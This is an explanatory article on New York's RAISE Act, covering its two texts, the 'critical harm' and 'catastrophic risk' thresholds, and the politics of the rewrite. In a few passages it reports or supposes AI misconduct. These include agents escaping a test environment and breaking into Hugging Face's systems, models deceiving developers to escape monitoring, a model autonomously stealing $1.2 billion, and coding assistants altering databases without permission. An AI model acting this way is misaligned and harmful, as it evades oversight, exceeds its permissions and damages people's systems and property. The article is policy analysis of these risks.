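# New York's RAISE Act and its "critical harm" threshold

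## The RAISE Act and its two texts

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, regulates the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the largest developers must publish their plans for preventing large-scale disasters, report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and register with a new state office.

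The act's best-known feature, its "critical harm" threshold, appears in the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 (the June 2025 text) but not in the law taking effect in 2027. The June 2025 text defines critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. Hochul signed that bill on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite (the final text) on 27 March 2026. The final text instead uses the term "catastrophic risk", which covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

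Many summaries still give the old figures. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) puts the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, which matches the bill it tracks but not the law that takes effect in 2027. Its automated summary also defines the covered models by computing power *or* cost, where the bill required both. Mondaq's *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Privacy Legislation in New York State* tells businesses that large developers must assess the risk of "critical harm" and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The requirement matches the earlier text and the date matches the later one, so no company will face the two together.

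### Which models and which companies

Both texts apply to "frontier models", which they identify mainly by whether training took more than 10^26 computational operations. These operations are the simple calculations used to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to complete that many. The amount of computation used in training only indirectly indicates what a model can do.

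The June 2025 text also required a computing cost above $100 million. It covered some smaller models that a developer had "distilled" from a frontier model, which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final text drops the cost condition and the distillation clause. It counts computing used for later fine-tuning towards the total, and it limits the category to general-purpose models that can be used for a wide range of tasks.

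The main duties fall on a smaller group of companies, which the two texts define differently. The June 2025 text defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The final text defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had spent heavily on training but sold little would meet only the first definition, though under the final text it would still be a "frontier developer" with lighter duties.

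### From bill to law

Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes followed in the Senate on 27 March. Two of the Senate bill's seventeen sponsors were Republicans. Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a legislative tracker's record of the bill, shows that it was amended on 3 and 9 June and passed both houses on 12 June. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript of that day's sitting, shows that the Rules Committee reported the bill to the floor in a list of dozens.

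The bill did not reach Hochul's desk until 9 December. She signed it ten days later, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In a memorandum with her signature, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

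New York regularly uses chapter amendments to change bills that the governor objects to but is willing to sign. The governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it, so the governor and the legislature first agree on changes. The governor then signs the original bill, which becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and the legislature passes a second bill amending that chapter. Until the second bill is enacted, the original text is the law, even though both sides have agreed to change it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed amendments.

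Legislators introduced the second bill, an amendment, in early January 2026 as A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. The version of S8828 that the New York State Senate publishes repeals the whole article that the June 2025 text had added to the General Business Law and replaces it with a new one under the same number and name. Most of the new article follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September 2025. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, so "the RAISE Act that Hochul signed" can refer to either of two texts.

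### Eight days in March 2026

The last section of the June 2025 text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), made it effective on the ninetieth day after it became law. It became law on 19 December 2025, so it took effect on 19 March 2026. The bill that postponed the effective date to 1 January 2027 became law on 27 March, eight days later.

On paper, the June 2025 text was in force for those eight days, including its "critical harm" threshold. A large developer that released a frontier model then needed a written safety protocol, had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation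 and up to $30 million for a later one, ten times the amounts in the final text. It was less clear how the text applied to models already on the market. Most of the duties applied "before deploying" a model, but the bill's definition of deployment included a developer's own use.

The replacement bill closed the gap with two clauses that apply at different times. The clause changing the start date applied immediately, but the repeal of the old article applies only when the original act takes effect, now 1 January 2027. The old definition of critical harm therefore remains in the dormant statute through the end of 2026 and is repealed on the day it would have started to apply again. The replacement has no clause about conduct between 19 and 27 March.

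Probably no one acted on the gap. The governor and the legislature had agreed in December to replace the text, and the replacement, with its 2027 date, had been in print since January. A lawsuit under the old article would have sought to enforce rules that the state was about to withdraw. Lawyers advising the industry also treated January 2027 as the start. The law firm Wiley's alert of 3 April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, gives that date in its headline.

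### What the final text requires

The central duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document in which a large frontier developer describes in detail how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law lists ten matters to cover. Among them are:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model crosses one
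- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- its response to incidents
- the risks from models that it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must follow the framework it writes, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

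Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

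Some information goes only to the state. Large frontier developers must send the new office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree another schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe it. The category covers:

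- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file incident reports. New York's freedom of information law does not cover the developers' incident reports, so the public will learn of them mainly through anonymized annual summaries, which the office must produce from 2028.

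A large frontier developer registers by filing a disclosure statement, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The statement names the company, its offices, its contact persons and its principal owners. Principal owners are those who hold at least 5 percent of a privately held company or at least 50 percent of a publicly traded one. Registered companies also share the cost of running the office.

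A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it breaches the publication or reporting duties, makes false statements about risk, or fails to follow its own framework. Even for a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is only about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, although repeated violations could add up. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. Private individuals cannot sue under the act.

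Failure to register has its own penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office can impose after a hearing. News coverage has tended to confuse this penalty with the $1 million one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for instance, puts the $1 million figure in a headline about registration.

### How the state has prepared

The final text creates an unnamed office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The name came from Hochul's AI agenda in early 2026, which included plans for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws in general (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). DIGIT can write regulations under the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements.

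On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law was to take effect, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. At the same time, she said that in November the state would begin directing large developers to register, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The registration portal opened on 10 November. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to register, and Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic among those required to do so.

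DIGIT collects the reports, but the attorney general, Letitia James, brings the lawsuits. On 17 November she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act under Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. It will also help enforce state laws on chatbots' handling of suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children and on AI-generated intimate images. In her office's newsletter, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) said the unit would focus on data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, and would lend its expertise to the office's other divisions. It is not yet clear how much of its time will go to frontier developers.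 Under the final text, DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general but does not have to send them.

Hochul said at the September announcement that the state could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down. In early November, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a possible second version of the legislation that would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit the computing power that AI companies use. DIGIT's rulemaking power probably does not extend that far, since the additions listed in the provision all concern reporting and publication. On outside audits, the final text only requires a large developer to describe how it handles the use of third-party assessors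 and to disclose how far they were involved with each new model.

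## What "critical harm" meant in the bill passed in June 2025

The June 2025 text published by the New York State Senate set three conditions for critical harm. The harm had to reach a minimum size, a large developer's handling of a frontier model had to have caused or "materially enabled" it, and it had to occur in one of two ways. An extra rule applied when another person did the harm.

### The definition

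The bill set the threshold at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property". The harm did not have to come from a single event. One hundred serious injuries with no deaths would have been enough, but Bores repeatedly shortened the threshold to "100 deaths" in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from about a month before the bill passed, which makes it sound higher than it was. The text did not define "serious injury". The wording on property was broad, since a theft damages the owner's right to the money even if nothing physical breaks.

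The harm had to be caused or materially enabled by a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model. "Use" covered a company running its own model internally, and "storage" could cover a model stolen from the company's servers. Because enabling the harm was enough, the model did not have to be the main cause, but the bill did not define how much help counted as "material".

The first of the two routes was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was conduct by an AI model, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a person did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or consist of soliciting or aiding such a crime. A court would therefore have had to imagine a person doing the same thing, rather than decide whether a model can intend anything, but it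 would still have needed a way to determine that imagined person's state of mind.

These routes left out many serious harms. If a criminal gang had used a model to help write malware, chosen the targets itself and done $5 billion of damage to hospitals, that would not have been critical harm, because the gang used none of the listed weapons and directed the attack throughout. Bores said in the interview that the bill did not require companies to consider cyber risk and that "maybe that ship has sailed". That was too sweeping, since a cyberattack that a model carried out alone could fit the second route. The drafters also had cyberattacks in mind, as New York Law Journal (2025) quotes their warning about "devastating cyberattacks".

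If another person inflicted the harm, it counted as the result of the developer's activities only when all of the following were true:

- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about
- the developer could reasonably have foreseen the person's conduct as a probable consequence
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

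This rule would have mattered in nearly every case involving a weapon, since it usually takes a person to build one and use it.

### What the term did in the bill

The term "critical harm" set the scope of a large developer's duties, but causing such harm was not itself an offence. The attorney general could sue over a breach of those duties even if no one had been harmed. If a developer met every duty and its model still contributed to a disaster, the developer would have had to file a report with the state but would not have faced a penalty.

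The written safety protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. It also had to cover cybersecurity, including against "sophisticated actors", a phrase Bores said was meant to include hostile states. The developer had to explain in detail how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and whether someone could increase that risk by modifying the model or running it with more computing power. The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place.

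The bill's strongest provision, which the final text drops, banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Bores compared the conduct he wanted to prevent with that of cigarette companies that knew their products caused cancer and denied it. The bill mostly let companies choose their own tests, but the ban meant they could not ignore a sufficiently bad result.

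The term also determined which events a developer had to report. Any known critical harm was a "safety incident". So were four other kinds of event, but only if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
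- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

The bill required reports only of events that increased the risk of critical harm, which excluded trivial ones. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, mentioned coding assistants that alter a database without permission, Bores said this might fit the first category but would need reporting only if it made a critical harm more likely. He said an employee forgetting to log out overnight would not count either, but China stealing the code would. A report could be short, with the date, the reason the event qualified and a plain description.

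Penalties depended on the severity of the violation, but the caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones did not rise with the size of the harm. A developer whose missing safeguards contributed to a $50 billion loss would have faced the same cap as one that only failed to publish its protocol. The attorney general could also seek a court order, and an order that stopped a product launch might have worried a company more than the fine. Victims could not sue under the act but kept any rights they had under other laws.

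### Three test cases

In case A, someone makes a chemical weapon with a model's help and seriously injures 70 people. Chemical weapons were covered, but the number of injured is 30 below the threshold, so this would not have been critical harm unless the property damage reached $1 billion. The developer would probably still have had to report the attack within 72 hours, because it was an unauthorized use that gave clear evidence of a greater danger. If the developer then left the model available unchanged, the attorney general could have argued that it was violating the deployment ban. A second attack that seriously injured 40 people might have brought the total over the threshold, because nothing in the bill prevented adding the injuries from the two attacks together.

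In case B, a model acting alone steals $1.2 billion through thousands of separate thefts. This was probably critical harm, because theft is a crime that requires intent, the losses are to rights in money, and no person intervenes. The definition measured the damage that flowed from the developer's use, storage or release of the model and did not limit it to one event, which weighs against a developer's argument that each theft was a separate and much smaller harm. The case is harder if a user had told the model to make money by any means available, because the text did not settle whether one instruction at the start amounts to "meaningful" human intervention.

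In Case C, a model runs a cyberattack that cuts a company's share value by $2 billion. Breaking into computers and destroying data can be crimes of intent, so the attack could qualify under the second route. It is less clear whether the fall in share value counts toward the $1 billion threshold. A broad reading would count it, because shares are property and these are now worth less. But every shareholder still owns the same shares with the same rights, and the price may recover within a week. A narrower reading would count only losses such as stolen funds, destroyed data and the cost of repairs, which might not reach $1 billion. The narrower reading seems somewhat more natural because the text referred to damage to rights, not to a fall in value, but no word such as "physical" or "direct" ruled out the broader one.

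### How the definition changed before passage

The figures of 100 people and $1 billion never changed. Both were already in the bill that Gounardes introduced in March 2025, which the New York State Senate also publishes. Most of the changes to the wording around them favored developers.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's activity | creation, use, storage or release | use, storage or release |
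| Model acting alone | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm by another person | counted if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | counted only if substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable |
| Outside audit | every year | none |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | none |
| Maximum penalty for breach of the safety duties | 5% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |

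The change to the rule on other people's conduct was probably the most important for the definition. Under the March wording, a developer could have been responsible for a crime it could not have foreseen or prevented, if its model made the crime substantially easier. The new penalties were higher than the old ones for a company that had spent less than $200 million on training and lower for one that had spent more. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the March bill would have allowed penalties of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

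One change broadened the bill: the June 2025 text added critical harm itself to the list of safety incidents, which in the March bill had included only the four kinds of warning event. In Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), a radio interview twelve days after passage, Bores discussed how the amendments had narrowed the bill.

The late amendments left some commentary out of date. The *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) from the Consumer Technology Association, a large trade group, addressed the first amended version and is dated 9 June, the day Open States records the second. The most common error since then concerns audits. WXXI News (2025) reported four days after the vote that the safety protocols would be subject to third-party review. *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes an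 annual independent auditor and gives the March wording on "limited" human intervention.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, also lists yearly independent reviews among the bill's requirements. The passed text contains no audit requirement, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a more reliable law firm summary, lists none. The Reason commentary probably relies on the March bill too, because it puts the penalties at $5 million to $15 million, which are 5 and 15 percent of $100 million. Its figure of 100 million people for critical harm matches no version of the bill.

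### Why 100 people and $1 billion

The sponsors' public statements explain the threshold's purpose better than they explain why it was set where it was. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) said that the bill focused on "the most urgent, severe risks", such as automated crime and bioweapons, but gave no reason for either figure in the threshold. Morgan Lewis says California's vetoed SB 1047 inspired the bill.

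The closest thing to an explanation for the threshold is Bores's remark on the podcast, "The fact that it's 100 deaths, I think, is part of the compromise." He had twice sent drafts to five or six major AI companies and said he had adopted perhaps 90 percent of the suggestions he received. He also argued that the board of any public company would be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This suggests that the number was partly a political choice, high enough that a company would find it awkward to object. The remark does not explain why the figure was 100 rather than 50 or 500, or why the damage figure was $1 billion.

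### Objections to the wording and the level

"Unreasonable risk" was probably the vaguest phrase in the bill. Reason Foundation objected in a commentary that the legislature had supplied no examples, metrics or probabilities and had left the matter to the attorney general. It also quoted Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear". Bores replied that the law has long relied on the judgment of a "reasonable person", and that detailed rules for AI would soon be out of date. He added that companies would mostly be "grading their own homework", because they would write their own safety plans in advance.

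The commentary overstated the attorney general's power. She could sue, but a court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, and the June 2025 text gave no agency the power to write rules. Bores's reply is still only partly convincing. Courts know roughly what reasonable driving is because they have decided many cases about it, but they have no such experience with AI-assisted pandemics. Labenz calculated that if a pandemic on the scale of Covid kills 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one amounts to 100 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone could give assurances that precise, and the text did not specify an acceptable probability.

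The threshold was arguably too high to cover most of the harm that AI does. Fraud against individuals would rarely reach it, and the attack in case A would not. Bores said that he had other bills for harms already occurring, and that he had aimed this one at longer-term dangers because fewer legislators were working on them. The bill also required developers to plan, test and report according to risk, so their duties began long before any harm reached the threshold. This works well for a danger that gives warning signs, such as a model that is becoming useful to weapon makers, but does little about widespread harm that is unlikely ever to add up to $1 billion.

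Labenz also raised the opposite concern, that 100 deaths is not a very high threshold when about that many people die on American roads every day. Bores answered that the bill was about weapons and automated crime, not accidents. That is nearly right, but the bill also covered conduct that would be criminally reckless if a person did it, so a few accidents might have qualified.

An industry coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), argued that the bill's supporters had not shown that it would meaningfully improve safety. With a threshold this high, that would be hard to show, because years might pass without a critical harm whether or not the law was working. The letter also argued that exempting Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for New York's universities, was an admission that the rules were unnecessary. Bores said academic research was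 exempt because universities do not face the same commercial pressure to skip a safety test. That is a reason to expect fewer failures from universities, but a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a university developed it.

The last objection, that developers would be held responsible for other people's crimes, is most serious for companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot monitor what users do or take the model back. Labenz gave the example of Meta, which can train a model to refuse dangerous requests but cannot stop someone from removing that training. Bores replied that the bill treated open and closed models alike, and that most people accept that some capabilities, such as producing powerful bioweapons, should not be available to everyone.

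The rule on intervening people gave developers considerable protection, and a separate clause let them argue that someone else was responsible. The protection was weaker for open models, because misuse of a model that anyone can download is easy to foresee. The bill also required that the harm be preventable. Read literally, this excluded any misuse that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped, so a company could have defended the release of a dangerous model by showing that nobody knew how to make it safe. A court would probably have avoided that result by treating withholding the weights as one of the available safeguards. A company that published them could then seldom have claimed that the harm was impossible to prevent.

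## How the governor, the sponsors, industry and advocates shaped the final law

The June 2025 text passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Six months later, Governor Hochul proposed replacing all of it. In the talks that followed, the sponsors recovered several provisions, but not the ban on releasing dangerous models or the test that based coverage on a company's training spending.

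### The negotiation

Both sides lobbied Hochul for months before the bill reached her. In early October 2025, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in New York. The group also texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose the bill, according to The American Prospect.

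Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill. She first proposed replacing its whole text with California's SB 53, almost word for word, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Lapowsky cited two people who had seen the governor's edits, one of whom summed up her message as "Take it or leave it."

The talks then stalled. Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer, and legislators would not accept it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. The two sides reached a deal in the week she signed the bill. It kept California's text as the base and added some of what the sponsors wanted.

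| | June 2025 text | Hochul's opening offer | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Is a reasonable belief that an incident occurred enough? | yes | no | yes |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | banned | not banned | not banned |
| Main duties apply to companies with | over $100 million spent on training compute | over $500 million in annual revenue | over $500 million in annual revenue |
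| Smaller models distilled from a frontier model | some covered | not covered | not covered |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors won two further changes. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk, whereas Hochul's draft required them to describe only how it would "approach" the risks. The state also gets a dedicated office with broad power to write rules. The California agency overseeing SB 53 has no such general power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

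The faster deadline helps less than it seems to, because the final text makes fewer events reportable. For example, developers must now report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press says California's version of this change turned an early warning system into "post-disaster documentation", and that New York copied it in 12 lines. This description is mostly right, but developers must still report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody has been hurt.

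### Hochul's stated reason

In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency*, quotes the memo's list of changes, which includes the published frameworks, the 72-hour reports, the new office and a provision for models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. A developer reporting an incident with such a model may state the limits of what it knows. This matters most to companies that release their models' weights, since they often cannot see what others do with them.

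The objection to vague wording had some basis, because the June 2025 text relied heavily on the phrase "unreasonable risk". LawAI, a legal research group, responds in a commentary that the same criticism could apply to any law, since all laws contain some vague terms.

Concerns about vagueness explain only part of the rewrite. Cutting the penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replacing the test of $100 million in computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue, made the law lighter without making it clearer. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) attributes the result to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties.

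Hochul's better argument, in a statement quoted by Axios, was that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act. Similar rules in two large states are harder to dismiss as a patchwork, and they give other states a model to copy.

One of Lapowsky's sources said that signing Hochul's version would differ little from vetoing the bill, because SB 53 already bound the same companies. This was nearly true of Hochul's opening offer, which mainly added a second state that could punish violations. It is less true of the final text, which has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and its own regulator.

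### Whom the revenue test leaves out

City & State notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or no revenue, so the revenue test exempts them from the main duties. Such a company could train a model as capable as its largest competitor's without having to publish a safety framework, register or send the state its assessments of internal use.

Some foreign developers also fall outside the main duties. City & State says the spending test would have covered companies in China, which generally have lower revenue. The dropped distillation clause was meant for firms like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained its models on the outputs of larger ones. The final text counts the revenue of affiliates, so a frontier lab inside a group as large as Alibaba would still qualify, and the source who told Lapowsky "They just let China off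 the hook" was overstating the change. New York would also have had trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

A revenue threshold is easier to check than one based on computing costs, which the June 2025 text left developers to estimate, and a company with high revenue can afford compliance staff. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a developer may build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

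In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop. It would also let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, restoring part of what the sponsors lost in 2025.

### How the sponsors defended the deal

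The sponsors presented the final law as stronger than California's SB 53. Gounardes called the RAISE Act "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had shown that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their joint press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists the provisions that go beyond California's.

The sponsors also had a good argument for passing any law. In a statement quoted by Reason Foundation, Bores said that many large AI companies had promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to have such plans or follow them. The final text requires both. However, it is much weaker than the sponsors' bill because it lets a company release a model after alarming test results, as long as the company follows its framework and reports the results honestly.

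### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic criticized the June 2025 text but supported the law that replaced it. In a thread on X that month, its co-founder Jack Clark objected to the unclear definitions. He also said that 72 hours was too short for reporting such a broad class of incidents, that companies might get no chance to correct a deficient plan before the state took action, and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies.

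Bores answered that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing. He was right about smaller companies, since few people would call a company that spends that much small. He added that courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He also said that letting companies correct every violation before enforcement would have made the law toothless. Clark's case on the definitions was stronger, and the final text does narrow the list of incidents.

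*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that after the signing, Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, welcomed the passage of AI transparency laws in two of the largest states. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Both companies gave up little by offering this support, because they already had to comply with California's SB 53.

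Both companies would prefer a single national standard, but Congress had not passed one. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* opposed blocking states from protecting their citizens if the federal government fails to act. The company was still making that case a year later, judging by the headline of The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

### Trade groups and investors

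Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, wanted the same rules in every state. On the day of the signing, it said that alignment with California would reduce "patchwork policy" and set clearer expectations for companies working across state lines (Tech:NYC, 2025). Only a handful of very large companies train frontier models, and they could meet both states' rules by following the stricter one, though each extra set of definitions costs money and takes lawyers' time. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul's opening offer went further than the local industry had asked.

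The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, paid for advertisements against the bill. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, put the cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 and the possible audience at more than two million people. YPulse, which names New York University and Cornell as members of the alliance, reported that the ads claimed the bill would "stifle job growth". The bill exempted academic research, so it seems unlikely that it would have had that effect at universities.

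Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly that laws like the RAISE Act would "slow American progress and open the door for China". This argument has some force if dozens of states write conflicting rules, but less against a single bill that mainly required developers to write a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The changes to the bill also did little to help American companies compete with China, because the revenue test and the loss of the distillation clause both favour Chinese developers with low revenue.

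### Safety advocates

Many advocates wanted Hochul to sign the June 2025 text unchanged, and more than 150 parents asked her to do so in a letter of 12 December. Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) compares AI with social media, whose makers in many cases "knew the harms their products were causing" and did nothing. The comparison is a persuasive argument for acting early but a weaker one for this bill, because the bill's threshold would have excluded most of the harm to children that the letter describes.

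Not all the advocates treated the rewrite as a defeat. The day after the signing, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had helped organize the letter, applauded a "victory over Big Tech AI bullying". Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Andrews that the New York and California laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Others complained that the amendments had considerably watered down the bill, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

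Advocates gained a stronger case in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside investigators got only limited information and a few days to review the incident. He used this to argue for state-licensed examiners, a stronger form of the outside audits that the sponsors had dropped before the June 2025 vote.

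Hochul moved in the same direction in September, with an announcement that Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called "a significant about-face" from the previous year. In November, while signing a ban on toys with AI chatbots, she said that AI regulation would be a key topic in her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

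### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In November it named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Its first advertisement against him said his bill would "crush innovation". The advertisement appeared in December, the same week Lapowsky reported Hochul's proposed rewrite.

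One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had "scared" the governor. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that campaign donations had no effect on her decisions. The timing fits the source's theory, but little else supports it. There was money on the bill's side too, since Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's own campaign.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by 39.1 percent to 35.0 percent. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that Leading the Future had spent $8.15 million against him and that groups favouring AI regulation had spent $19.26 million for him. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* quotes Bores as saying that his opponents had spent more than $10 million.

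Brockman and other investors funded one side of the race. The other side included a group to which Anthropic had given $20 million, though Anthropic said that money could not go to federal elections. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) simplifies this by describing the race as a contest between the two companies.

The result is weak evidence of whether the attacks worked, because Lasher had been expected to win and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He also promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. The signal seems to have been weak in New York, given that Gounardes introduced a stronger bill four months later.

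### Federal pressure

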